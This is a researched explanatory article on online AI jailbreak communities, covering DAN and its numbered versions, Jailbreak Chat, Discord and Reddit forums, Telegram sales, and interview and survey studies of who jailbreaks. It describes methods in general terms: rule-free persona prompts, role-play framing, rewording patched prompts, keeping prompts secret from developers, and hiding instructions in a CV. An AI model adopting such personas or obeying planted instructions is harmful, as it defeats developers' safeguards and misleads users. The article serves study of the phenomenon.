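# Online jailbreak communities: who joins them, why, and by what rules

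## What is a jailbreak community, and how did the first ones form?

Jailbreak communities are groups of people who meet online to share ways of making AI chatbots produce what their developers trained them to refuse. The first ones formed in the weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Members have since gathered on Reddit, Discord, imageboards and X (formerly Twitter). Someone posts the prompt they typed into a chatbot, or a screenshot of the reply. Others try the prompt, report whether it still works, and reword it when it stops working.

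### Why chatbots refuse, and what a jailbreak is

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. A model trained only to predict internet text will continue almost any text, including slurs and instructions for crimes, so developers train it further. For ChatGPT, OpenAI used a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge sample replies, and the training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer, which for some requests is a refusal.

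A second line of defence sits outside the model. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes separate filters that check a model's input and output and block anything in a forbidden category. Some newer filters run while the model is still writing. The Constitutional Classifiers that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, presented in 2025 can stop a reply partway through, as the software developer Simon Willison noted on his weblog. "Guardrails" is the usual word for the training, the filters and the developer's standing instructions together.

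*Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) gives a mild example of a jailbreak. ChatGPT declined to explain how to pick a lock, citing the law, but answered when a user put the same question inside a role-play. Training makes a refusal likely, but it does not give the model a list of banned requests to check against, so a request in unfamiliar wording can fall outside the cases the training covered.

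A jailbreak is an input, or series of inputs, that gets an AI model to produce what its developer trained or set it to refuse. The US standards agency NIST (2025) puts more emphasis on purpose, defining a jailbreak as an attack by the model's own user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". The two definitions usually cover the same cases, but they diverged in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because officials had learned of a jailbreak. The security expert Katie Moussouris, quoted by Willison, had read the government's report. By her account, Fable 5 refused when testers asked it to review some code for security problems, but complied when they asked it to fix the code. The testers then turned the result into test scripts by hand. Moussouris considered this an ordinary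 request from a defender, not a bypass. Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". What counts as a jailbreak depends on what the developer meant the model to refuse, which outsiders often have to guess.

### Prompt injection and paid red teaming

In a jailbreak, the person using the model wants the forbidden reply. People often confuse this with prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a text that a model will later read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications and wants an honest score. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may treat that line as an instruction because it has no firm boundary between the recruiter's words and the candidate's.

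In practice, the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" overlap. NIST also recognises a direct form of prompt injection, in which users themselves type the text that competes with an application's instructions. Early newspaper reports used "prompt injection" to describe how users got a chatbot to reveal its hidden rules. More than a year after ChatGPT's release, Willison (2024) was still complaining that people wrote "prompt injection" when they meant "jailbreaking".

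Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses so that they can be fixed. The name comes from war games, in which a red team plays the enemy. On a paid red team, the employer chooses the target and receives the findings, whereas a hobbyist picks the target and usually posts the result publicly. The techniques may be identical. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), based on interviews with 28 practitioners in the winter of ChatGPT's release, extended the term to unpaid people who attack models and share the outputs "for the benefit of model development and public knowledge". That definition fits many of the interviewees, but it assumes good intentions, so it is too generous to apply to everyone who trades jailbreaks. The interviewers concede that nobody was likely to tell them about anything illegal.

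The people doing it had not agreed on a name either. When asked what they called the activity, six interviewees said "prompt engineering", four said "red teaming", four said "prompt injection" and only two said "jailbreaking". Others suggested "scrying", "alchemy" and "spellcasting".

### When a crowd becomes a community

A jailbreak community is a group of people who post jailbreaks, keep meeting, use the same words, know each other by name or handle, and hold each other to some rules. Thousands of people can post jailbreaks without forming one.

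All four features of a community were visible early on, at least in a small circle. One interviewee told Inie and colleagues that the active core on Twitter was "maybe at most like a dozen people", who ended up in the same group chats and built on each other's ideas as improvising actors do. They called prompts "spells" and models "demons". A few prolific users kept collections of prompts that others, including model developers, treated as a public resource. Interviewees were careful not to take credit for prompts that someone else had written. Customs became more formal on the larger forums, where users labelled jailbreaks with agreed tags and laid them out in a standard format, which helped Shen and colleagues pick them out from ordinary Reddit and Discord posts.

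Few accounts in the same study's sources posted jailbreak prompts regularly. Of the 803 that posted any between December 2022 and December 2023, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept revising and posting them over more than 100 days. These counts leave out people who commented regularly but never posted a prompt. The "131 jailbreak communities" that the study reports are clusters of similar prompts grouped by an algorithm, and the people who wrote the prompts in a cluster may never have been in contact.

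### From screenshots to DAN

Before ChatGPT, a small number of people were already coaxing chatbots into saying what their makers forbade. In December 2022 the blog Astral Codex Ten observed that every corporate chatbot went through the same cat-and-mouse routine with journalists. ChatGPT was free and open to anyone with a browser, and many more people immediately began trying. By the end of the first day users had found several ways past its refusals, and the post *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* gathered examples from Twitter into what its author believed was the first such collection. By 4 December Willison had seen people call the process "jailbreaking". According to Inie and colleagues, public demonstrations of failures also followed within hours whenever a large company later released a new model.

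Reddit users soon began to post the prompts themselves, not just screenshots of the results, so that others could copy them. The most famous was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". It was a persona prompt, a text that tells the model to play a character who is free of its rules. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) traced it to a 22-year-old college student who gave only the name Walker and posted as u/walkerspider. Walker had been reading r/ChatGPT, the Reddit forum for ChatGPT's users, where people were showing one another how to make the chatbot imitate a computer terminal or a teenage "mean girl". Walker's post, "DAN is my new friend", rose to the top of the forum in December 2022. Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, adds that the prompt took about an hour and a half of testing, and that Walker meant it as a neutral alternative to the deliberately "evil" versions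 of ChatGPT then filling the forum.

It is not quite certain that Walker invented DAN. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* names a different Reddit user, u/Seabout, as the author of the first instructional guide to DAN, dated 15 December 2022. The accounts may both be true, since one person could have invented the character and another written the instructions. The two news reports are better evidence of who had the idea because they are based on interviews with Walker, though on that point they rely largely on Walker's word.

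Within days some users found that the prompt had stopped working. They changed the wording until it worked again and posted the result under a new version number. David Blunk, whom Getahun also interviewed, came up with DAN 3.0. DAN 5.0, by a user called SessionGloomy, appeared on 4 February 2023 and spread far beyond the forum. Three days later, according to a Vice report that month, Reddit already had DAN 6.0 and a shortened version called SAM, for "Simple DAN". By then the people writing these prompts were comparing their work with each other's. SessionGloomy told Getahun about wanting to see how the post would do against those of "the other DAN makers".

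Members blamed the failures on patching, a developer's change to a model or filter that stops a known jailbreak from working. Their guess was probably right, as OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had said in December that the company was updating the model every week. But OpenAI declined to comment on DAN to The Washington Post and rarely discusses how it handles particular loopholes, and a prompt can also fail by chance because a chatbot's replies vary from one attempt to the next. Firmer evidence came later, when Shen and colleagues tested collected jailbreaks on the version of ChatGPT released on 6 November 2023. About 71 percent of the jailbreaks succeeded less than a tenth of the time, and the researchers inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it.

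The numbered versions did a lot to hold people together. Because the prompt broke every week or two, its users had a reason to come back, compare notes and learn who was good at fixing it.

### Jailbreak Chat

By early 2023, jailbreak prompts were scattered across Reddit threads, Discord channels and screenshots, and some had already stopped working. Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, built a website called Jailbreak Chat to collect them. According to Metz, Albert posted prompts found on Reddit and other forums alongside original ones. Visitors could add their own, try other people's, and vote each one up or down according to how well it worked. In February Albert started a newsletter, The Prompt Report, which had several thousand followers by April. *Why "Jailbreaking" ChatGPT is a public service*, from the podcast The Cognitive Revolution,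 introduced Albert as the curator of the most successful jailbreaks.

The site's voting system was new. On a forum, a prompt could rise because it was funny or because its author was well known. Here users were supposed to vote on whether a prompt worked, so a newcomer could find out without knowing anybody. The votes were a rough measure because people based them on their own trials, with whatever questions they happened to ask, and votes from before a patch could keep a prompt near the top after it had stopped working. One of the site's featured personas, which had worked on the original model behind ChatGPT, succeeded only occasionally on GPT-4, the model OpenAI released that March.

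Shen and colleagues found only 79 prompts on the site, and no updates after May 2023. It still became a standard source for researchers. Liu and colleagues, for example, used 78 prompts from it in an early academic classification of jailbreaks. Discussion moved to other places, including the subreddit r/ChatGPTJailbreak and the Discord server BASI.

### Old habits, and a lower barrier

The word "jailbreak" comes from the iPhone, whose owners broke Apple's restrictions to install apps that Apple had not approved. Inie and colleagues describe two other precedents. Many people broke the copy protection on computer games as a hobby, enjoying the contest with the publisher for its own sake. In 1988, Robert Tappan Morris released a program that spread by itself through a loophole in Unix mail software and brought down the early internet. According to the account Inie and colleagues cite, he wrote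 it "simply to see if it could be done". Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society gave Metz an earlier example, the phone phreaks, who from the 1950s learned to manipulate the telephone system, most famously by reproducing the tones that gave them free calls.

Game cracking is probably the closest match to AI jailbreaking, because game publishers also kept changing their protections. The Morris worm is a precedent for curiosity that causes accidental harm, but hardly for a community, since it was one person's work. iPhone jailbreaking supplied the name, but the comparison is partly misleading. A jailbroken phone stays altered and belongs to the person who altered it, while jailbreaking ChatGPT affects only one conversation and leaves the model on OpenAI's servers unchanged.

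Most of these older pursuits demanded technical knowledge, and so did earlier attacks on AI. Researchers had long been able to make a classifier label an image an ostrich by changing it too slightly for a person to notice, but this took mathematics and code. Some attacks required little skill, such as disguising words to get past a spam filter, but little was at stake. Attacks on chatbots are written in ordinary language. One person who spoke to Inie and colleagues challenged friends and family to get a model to suggest crimes. Inie and colleagues also summarise a user study by Yu and colleagues, in which people with no background in computing or expertise in language models managed to jailbreak them. Among the 92 participants, though, those who rated their own knowledge higher tended to succeed more often.

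Writing a jailbreak prompt still takes some skill. The ones that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens (the word fragments that models process), about one and a half times the length of an ordinary shared prompt. But most users never have to write one because they can copy someone else's, and this is a large part of what a community offers a beginner.

Anyone can see from a screenshot whether the chatbot refused, but it is much harder to tell whether the answer is any good. In the early exchanges that The Washington Post reported, for example, DAN named the CIA as President Kennedy's killer and predicted, to the minute, when AI would escape human control.

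## Where do members gather, and how is the activity organised?

Members develop new jailbreaks mostly on Discord and share them with a wider audience on Reddit. Many of the prompts later appear on prompt-sharing sites, where users post, search and rate prompts of all kinds. Posts on X direct newcomers to the other platforms, and some sellers offer jailbreaks on Telegram.

The design of Reddit and Discord explains much of how members organise their activity. Reddit consists of public forums called subreddits, where posts stay up, search engines can find them and votes push popular ones to the top. Discord consists of servers, which people enter through an invitation link, and each server has channels where members chat in real time. Several people on Discord can try out a wording together within minutes, but someone who arrives a month later may struggle to find the result. Researchers can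 download a subreddit's posts without joining it, but they have to get into a Discord server before they can collect its messages.

### Where jailbreaks appeared in 2023

The most detailed count covers only the communities' first year, from December 2022 to December 2023. Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from three subreddits, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets. Of these prompts, 1,405 were jailbreaks.

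The researchers relied mainly on users' own labels to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. On the general forum r/ChatGPT and on r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, they took posts tagged "Jailbreak" or "Bypass & Personas". On r/ChatGPTJailbreak, they treated every post as a candidate. A program then extracted any text in the forum's usual format for prompts, and two of the researchers read each result. On the websites, they identified jailbreaks by the tag or the word "jailbreak". As a check, three people independently labelled a random sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and agreed almost perfectly (Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 means complete agreement).

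The check supports the labels on the prompts in the collection, but it cannot show how many jailbreaks the method missed. Walker posted DAN on r/ChatGPT in December 2022, for example, but the collection's earliest jailbreak from that forum dates from February 2023. The 1,602 posts from r/ChatGPTJailbreak yielded only 225 prompts. Many of the other posts were presumably questions, news and feedback, but some probably contained jailbreaks in a form the program did not recognise.

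The researchers found their Discord servers by searching a public directory for "ChatGPT". Of the 20 largest, they kept the six that had channels for collecting prompts. This search missed servers that were not in the directory or that dealt with other models. The overall proportion of jailbreaks, 9 percent, therefore depends heavily on which places the researchers chose and does not show how common jailbreaking was among ChatGPT's users.

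Over the whole period, 469 of the jailbreaks came from Discord, 425 from Reddit, 509 from websites and two from the datasets. Discord and Reddit together supplied between 62 and 100 percent of each month's jailbreaks until August 2023, but from September websites supplied more than 75 percent.

The change in users' habits that Shen and colleagues inferred from this favoured a single site, FlowGPT, where users label prompts with their own tags. Jailbreak Chat was already dormant, and the last jailbreaks from AIPRM, a browser extension with a library of prompts, date from June, so all the website jailbreaks from September onwards must have come from FlowGPT. People there had begun to package a jailbreak with a model and release the combination as a ready-made service. The researchers thought Reddit and Discord were becoming places to promote these services. Two of the larger families of similar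 jailbreaks, both dating from after May 2023, appeared only on FlowGPT.

### A few regulars and many one-time posters

Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 28 kept posting them for more than 100 days. These 28, about 3 percent of the accounts, posted nine jailbreaks each on average. Together they posted about 252, or 18 percent of the total. The table shows the same calculation for the other accounts.

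| Accounts | Number | Share of accounts | Jailbreaks | Share of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted once | 632 | 79% | 632 | 45% |
| Active for more than 100 days | 28 | 3% | about 252 | 18% |
| All others | 143 | 18% | about 440 | 31% |
| Sources without account names | – | – | 81 | 6% |

Regulars each posted many more jailbreaks than other members, but people who posted only one supplied nearly half of the collection. Shen and colleagues concluded that most posters were amateurs and that their prompts were unreliable. The comments under a jailbreak often discussed whether it worked.

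Prompt counts probably understate what the regulars contributed. The most active user refined and posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers between February and October 2023. This user also discussed strategy with other members and quickly adapted GPT-3.5 prompts to newer models, including GPT-4 and Google's Bard. On the Spreadsheet Warriors server, three accounts posted all 61 jailbreaks that the researchers collected.

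Most jailbreaks did not spread widely. Of the study's 131 clusters of similar prompts, 91 percent contained fewer than nine prompts. These small clusters came from an average of two accounts in two places and lasted 42 days, compared with averages of 24 accounts, seven places and 208 days for the larger ones. According to Shen and colleagues, this is probably because users shared and reworked the prompts that worked and abandoned the others.

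Few people seem to have posted jailbreaks in more than one place under the same name. The account counts for the individual sources add up to 838, which is 35 more than the total of 803, so at most 35 accounts posted jailbreaks in more than one source. The true number of people who did so was probably higher, because someone with different names on Reddit and Discord is counted as two people.

### Discord, Telegram and other places since 2025

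A later count also found more jailbreaks on Discord than anywhere else. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) used automated collectors from January to May 2025 on Reddit, Discord, X, security forums and GitHub, where programmers publish code. Of the 198 prompts left after near-duplicates were removed, 85 (42.9 percent) came from Discord, 62 from Reddit, 36 from GitHub and 15 from the forums.

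They describe the Discord prompts as "first-seen" on that platform, but they analysed a single snapshot and did not trace each prompt to its earliest appearance. The sample is also small, skewed and limited to public channels in English. On Reddit, the collectors monitored r/ChatGPT, r/PromptEngineering and r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run models on their own computers, but not r/ChatGPTJailbreak. Including it would almost certainly have raised Reddit's share. The collectors also monitored X, but it does not appear in the results. They did not monitor prompt-sharing sites, so the study cannot show whether the move to FlowGPT lasted.

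The two counts are easier to compare when limited to Discord and Reddit. Discord supplied 52 percent of the jailbreaks from those two platforms in the 2023 collection and 58 percent in the 2025 collection. The teams chose their servers and subreddits so differently that a six-point gap is not evidence of a trend.

The kinds of jailbreak differed by platform. About half of those from Discord relied on psychological pressure, such as an emotional appeal, while nearly half of those from Reddit used role-play and two-thirds of those from GitHub were technical. Gasmi and colleagues tested 71 altered versions of every prompt on nine commercial models. The Discord prompts succeeded slightly more often than the rest, in 2.8 percent of attempts, compared with 2.1 percent for Reddit and 1.3 percent for GitHub. They attribute this to Discord's live conversation, which lets members refine an attack quickly.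 That may be right, but they did not measure how members worked together, and they found that platform had small effects.

Ryan Aliapoulios, a researcher at Open Measures, a company that tracks activity on fringe platforms, told IT Brew that jailbreaking was once "a niche community interest" and is now spread across platforms that each have a role. The outlet's article, *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, summarises his view that people discover jailbreaks on the anonymous imageboard 4chan, develop them together on Discord, sell them on Telegram and promote them on X.

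The evidence for these roles is uneven. Both counts of prompts are consistent with much of the development happening on Discord, but neither covered 4chan or Telegram. Aliapoulios called the description of X more a subjective interpretation than a finding from data, and based it on how often posts there link to Discord and other places where people try out new techniques. IT Brew gives no figures for any of the four roles, and its one example of a sale on Telegram involves data stolen from a company.

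Open Measures' *In 2026, New Threats Are Emerging on 6 Platforms*, from September 2026, describes Telegram as a primary marketplace for international cybercriminals. It reports that keyword-matching activity rose fourfold between 2025 and 2026 in channels Open Measures had identified as belonging to brokers of stolen accounts. This shows that Telegram has a large criminal market, but the increase was measured in channels selling stolen accounts, not jailbreaks.

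*LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), from ZeroFox, another security company, gives better evidence of a trade in jailbreaks. ZeroFox's analysts found people on a Telegram channel offering jailbreaks for two of Anthropic's models, Claude 4.6 and Opus 4.8. They also followed discussions on dark-web forums, which people reach through software that hides their identity. A Russian-speaking member of one forum was posting about Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 10 June 2026, the day after their release. ZeroFox describes the jailbreaks under discussion as "alleged", and some sellers may well have had nothing that worked.

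A prompt that anyone can copy from Reddit is hard to sell, so this trade depends on sellers keeping their methods secret or on buyers not knowing where to find free prompts. It therefore probably involves a different group from the members who swap prompts for free, though some people may do both. No public prompt in the 2025 count scored above 47 on a 100-point risk scale. Gasmi and colleagues suppose that the most dangerous techniques stay in private or criminal channels, which is plausible, but they did not examine those channels.

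Some companies now run their own gathering places. In October 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan relaunched its Arena, an online contest in which people try to jailbreak models from leading AI developers. Contestants have permission to do this, whereas members of other communities don't ask for it. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the new version focuses on AI agents and offers $300,000 in prizes.

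### Did jailbreaking shrink or move?

Jailbreaks are now a rare topic on r/ChatGPT, where DAN became famous. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the topics of 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025. The share of posts about jailbreaking through DAN or other personas fell from 2.0 percent in March 2023 to 0.3 percent in November 2025, which is roughly one post every three days at the forum's three-year average of 125 posts a day. The share about jailbreak prompts or techniques in general fell from 3.8 to 0.4 percent.

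The general decline was statistically significant as a long-run trend, but the decline in persona posts was not. The researchers tested for a trend by fitting a straight line through the period, and they acknowledge that this method suits steady changes better than brief surges. Interest in DAN was probably such a surge, so the non-significant result is little reason to doubt that interest faded.

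The reason jailbreaks disappeared from the forum is harder to establish. Dai and colleagues left out deleted and removed posts, so stricter moderation would produce the same pattern as users losing interest. They explain most declining topics by saying that ChatGPT became ordinary and people no longer found its basic uses worth a post. For subjects such as programming, they add that discussion may have moved to specialist subreddits. They do not apply this explanation to jailbreaks, but it seems to fit them well.

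One reason to think so is that r/ChatGPTJailbreak grew while the topic was fading on r/ChatGPT. It had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues collected their data in 2023, and 229,000 in December 2025. Another is that users of r/ChatGPT kept complaining about restrictions, though they no longer posted many ways round them there. Posts about censorship or content restrictions made up 5.9 percent of the total in January 2023 and 5.4 percent in November 2025.

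Interest also seems to have grown among criminals. *AI Jailbreaking Interest Surged 50% in 2024* (Kishon, 2025) described cybercriminals constantly sharing new techniques in underground communities. Kishon wrote for KELA, a company that monitors such communities and, like Open Measures and ZeroFox, has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

The activity probably moved more than it shrank. It is less clear how much jailbreaking goes on in the specialist forums, because the evidence of their growth is mostly member counts.

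### What a member count measures

r/ChatGPTJailbreak was much the largest of the specialist communities whose size is known, though Reddit has since banned it. On Discord, BASI, the server associated with a jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator, has more than 20,000 members. A server run by another jailbreaker, David McCarthy, has nearly 9,000. For comparison, r/ChatGPT already had 2.3 million members in 2023.

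These totals include everyone who joined and did not leave. Some members copied one prompt and never came back, and others have abandoned their accounts or opened several. Adding the totals together would overcount members, because a person who belonged to the subreddit and both servers counts three times. Some members, such as journalists and researchers, only watch, and Gasmi and colleagues used an automated collector to read public Discord servers.

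Judging by the 2023 data, only a small share of r/ChatGPTJailbreak's members contributed to it. The 225 jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues took from the forum over about ten months came from 183 accounts, or 1.4 percent of its members. The active group was certainly larger, because this figure leaves out people who tested prompts and reported back, asked questions, or posted jailbreaks that the study's program did not pick up. Even if five times as many people took part, they would have made up only about 7 percent of the members.

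The active share could well have been lower in 2025, because a forum that grows by attracting newcomers who want a prompt to copy will gain readers faster than authors. Member counts also miss people who read the subreddit without joining, which anyone could do. The number of different people who posted or commented each month would be much more useful, but communities seldom publish it.

### One jailbreak, from Discord to Reddit

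One family of similar prompts shows how a jailbreak could spread. Shen and colleagues named it "Anarchy", after a word that recurs in the prompts, which pushed the model to give unethical or amoral answers. The earliest prompt in the collection appeared on Discord on 3 April 2023, and the family stayed there for more than three months.

This was apparently deliberate. In the prompts and the comments on them, the researchers found people explicitly asking others not to share the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. Members believed that OpenAI patched the jailbreaks it could see, so they had a reason to keep a working jailbreak among themselves. This meant that fewer people could test and improve it.

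The secrecy eventually failed. Anarchy prompts reached a website after 109 days, in late July, and Reddit after 142 days, in late August. This was unusually slow, as jailbreaks appeared on websites an average of 23 days after they first turned up on Reddit or Discord. DAN also spread faster than the Anarchy prompts. The first version in the collection appeared on r/ChatGPTPromptGenius on 8 January 2023, and variants had reached other subreddits or Discord channels by 9 February.

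The last Anarchy prompt in the collection dates from 9 September 2023, less than three weeks after the first one on Reddit. Perhaps the jailbreak stopped working once it was public, as the people on Discord had feared, or users lost interest. The exact date of a patch is unknown. Shen and colleagues tried 55 jailbreaks, including five Anarchy prompts, on the November version of ChatGPT. Most of the 55 hardly worked any more, so there is a good chance that most of the Anarchy prompts had failed by then.

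It is also unclear how OpenAI would have learned of the jailbreak. A developer's staff can read Reddit, and they may notice a popular prompt in the model's usage records. A report from a member is less likely. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* argues that outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak to a developer, and that most existing channels demand overly broad confidentiality agreements. Even academics had trouble getting an answer. Shen and colleagues sent their findings to OpenAI, three other organisations that had released models, and FlowGPT. By the time they submitted their paper, only LMSYS, the group that developed Vicuna, had acknowledged the report, although the researchers also mention that FlowGPT's security team was investigating.

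Rewording could restore a jailbreak weakened by a patch. In the researchers' tests, changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate against the November version from 48 to 86 percent. A member whose prompt had stopped working therefore had good reason to take it back to Discord and try a new wording.

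## Who takes part?

Most people who have tried to jailbreak a chatbot appear to be ordinary users who don't belong to a jailbreak community. Inside the communities, hobbyists probably outnumber people who work in AI or computer security. The evidence for both statements is indirect, because nobody seems to have published a survey of the members of a jailbreak subreddit or Discord server.

### The first interview study

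The most detailed study of individual jailbreakers is still the one by Inie and colleagues, who interviewed 28 people by video call in December 2022 and January 2023. They chose people for what they knew rather than at random (purposive sampling), starting with the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking, mainly on Twitter, Discord and Slack. At the end of each interview, they asked whom else to interview (snowball sampling).

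The interviewees included research scientists, software engineers, professors, students, an artist, a game designer and a penetration tester, who breaks into computer systems with the owner's permission. One person handled inventory at a weed farm, and another was not working. Their employers included Microsoft, Google and several universities. Inie and colleagues listed the jobs separately from the other details to protect the interviewees' anonymity. They did not say how many people held each job, so the list does not show which occupations were typical.

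The interviewees were highly educated overall. Half had a postgraduate degree, including eight with a PhD, although two had stopped at high school and one had dropped out of community college. Some belonged to professional red teams, but most attacked models in their own time. The amateurs usually spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attempt.

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people, 24 of them men. They had approached twelve practitioners who were not men, but only four agreed to an interview. If all twelve had accepted, they would have made up a third of the sample, so refusals explain part of the imbalance. The researchers do not report how many men declined, so we can't tell whether women were more reluctant.

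They suggest that they found so few women because jailbreaking is a form of tinkering, and women in earlier research on technology expressed less interest in tinkering than men did. They leave this explanation for others to test. The sampling method may also have contributed, because people tend to recommend people they know, so a search that starts in a mostly male circle is likely to find mostly men.

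### What 28 interviews can show

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people using grounded theory, a method that builds a theory of an activity from interviews instead of starting from a hypothesis. They asked people to share their screens and attack a model during the conversation. The recordings totaled 1,603 minutes, just under an hour per person, and the researchers applied 265 different labels to passages in the transcripts. They considered the sample large enough because the later interviews added little to the categories they had already built.

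Interviews with people chosen in this way work well for discovering what kinds of people take part and how they think, but they cannot show how common anything is. A single interviewee from a weed farm is enough to show that jailbreaking had spread beyond the technology industry. However, 24 of the 28 interviewees were men, and this does not mean that 86 percent of jailbreakers were. Inie and colleagues mostly avoid giving numbers for this reason.

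The sample also favours people who post openly. The paper thanks 26 of the participants by name or online handle, which suggests that few of them felt they had much to hide. Someone who traded jailbreaks privately, or used them for fraud, would have been harder to find and less likely to agree to a recorded interview. Some well-known jailbreakers protect their identities even when they speak publicly. When Pliny the Liberator and a collaborator, John V, appeared on Latent Space's podcast *Jailbreaking AGI*, the producers changed their voices.

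Some of the evidence about the early circle overlaps because the circle was so small. The participants whom the paper thanks include Simon Willison, whose weblog is a main source for the history of the word "jailbreaking", and Jonathan Stray, one of the paper's three authors. Stray was apparently the interviewee whom the other two invited to help analyse the transcripts because they valued his knowledge of certain societal perspectives. His involvement gave the team an insider's understanding, but it also meant that a participant helped interpret what the others had said.

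The interviews' main limitation today is that they ended before DAN 5.0 spread beyond Reddit and well before r/ChatGPTJailbreak grew large. Inie and colleagues call their findings a snapshot of late 2022 and early 2023. The findings describe the people who started the activity, and those who joined later through a large forum may be quite different.

### How many ordinary users have tried it?

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed the general public instead. In June and July 2024 they screened 3,270 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The group closely matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,166 used a chatbot at least once a week, and the final analysis covered 906 of them.

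Grosse and Ebert left the word "jailbreak" out of their questionnaire because people may jailbreak a chatbot without knowing the term. They first asked whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused to answer a question or perform a task. They then asked those who said yes whether they had ever tried to make the chatbot produce something it had at first refused. In all, 231 people had tried, about half of them more than once.

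Grosse and Ebert put the share of jailbreakers at 28 percent (231 of the 834 people whose answers about refusals they report), or 25 percent of all 906 regular users. Only 351 people had ever noticed a refusal, but about two-thirds of them had tried to get round it, so this seems to be the normal response among people who notice one.

This definition of jailbreaking is much looser than the one a forum member would use. It includes failed attempts and the rewording of harmless questions that the chatbot had misunderstood. One respondent explained that the chatbot "had interpreted my input incorrectly". Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may better describe most cases. Some respondents may also have misunderstood the questions. In an early trial, three volunteers found all the questions about jailbreaking unclear, so the researchers had to rewrite them.

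Among the regular users, 168 of the 520 men (32 percent) had tried jailbreaking, twice the rate among women (60 of 380, or 16 percent). A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Women made up 42 percent of the regular users but only 26 percent of the jailbreakers. People who felt more confident with chatbots were also more likely to have tried jailbreaking.

However, when Grosse and Ebert combined gender, age, confidence and other traits in one statistical model, it could not predict who jailbroke. This is hard to reconcile with the gap between men and women. Perhaps the model covered only people who had met a refusal, since only they were asked about getting round one, while the comparison of men and women covered everybody. If so, part of the gap could arise because men run into refusals more often.

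Very recent and very long-term users jailbroke more than those in between, although Grosse and Ebert saw no clear pattern. The earliest starting point respondents could choose was "more than one year ago". In mid-2024 this covered everyone who had started by mid-2023, so the survey cannot separate people who tried ChatGPT in its first weeks from those who started six months later.

### Most jailbreakers belong to no community

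Grosse and Ebert did not ask about membership of online communities, but a rough calculation shows that few of the people who had tried jailbreaking can have belonged to one. If a little over a third of UK adults were weekly users, and about a quarter of those had tried jailbreaking, then about 9 percent of UK adults, or nearly five million people, had tried it. r/ChatGPTJailbreak had 229,000 members worldwide at the end of 2025. Even if all of them had been British, they would have amounted to about 5 percent of the nearly five million.

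The estimate of five million is probably too high. People who answer surveys on Prolific are all online and may use chatbots more than average, and many of the attempts they reported were trivial. But even if only one in ten of these attempts counted as jailbreaking, about half a million people in the United Kingdom would have tried it, twice the worldwide membership of the largest specialist forum.

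Many of these people may still have used a community's work without joining it, but the survey does not show how many respondents wrote their own wording and how many copied someone else's.

### How much expertise does it take?

An experiment from the GPT-3.5 era showed that beginners could often jailbreak a model without a community's help. For *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) recruited 92 people who had used ChatGPT, through social media and word of mouth. The researchers asked them to rate their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10, and chose the participants so that half were "novices" (5 or below) and half were "experts".

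Everyone's task was to get GPT-3.5 to help write a believable fake news story. They could try as often as they liked but could not consult one another. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help design their prompts, but this made no statistically significant difference to how detailed their results were.

Most novices began by making the request directly, and the model always refused. Many then found ways to disguise the request's purpose, and their ideas were more varied than those of the experts, most of whom imitated well-known jailbreaks. But experts tended to get more detailed answers and to succeed more than once, while some novices failed every time.

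The experiment was an easy test by today's standards. Developers have since strengthened their guardrails. A fake news story also doesn't have to be accurate, so a beginner could succeed without knowing whether the model's answer was correct. The "experts" had rated their own expertise, and few gave themselves a score of 8 or more. A beginner who attacks a current model is more likely to need a prompt written by someone else.

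*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025), a more recent study, covers more than two million real conversations, in which jailbreak attempts overlapped substantially in complexity with ordinary chats. This fits the view that many attempts take no special skill, but it is weak evidence about the people involved, because a beginner who pastes in an expert's prompt produces the same text as the expert.

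### Amateurs and professionals today

The best available description of a present-day community's members comes from the journalist Jamie Bartlett, who reported in April 2026 that those on the Discord server run by David McCarthy were mostly amateurs and part-timers. Shen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from posting records in 2023, when most accounts that shared a jailbreak did so only once. But Bartlett's "mostly" could mean anything from a narrow majority to nearly everyone, and the people who talk most on a server may differ from those who never post.

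On a page advertising an online course, McCarthy, who led r/ChatGPTJailbreak for nearly two years, describes jailbreakers as people who attack AI "for reasons too numerous to count" and red teamers as professionals who attack it in order to fix it. The page also introduces McCarthy as an AI red teamer, so one person can evidently be both.

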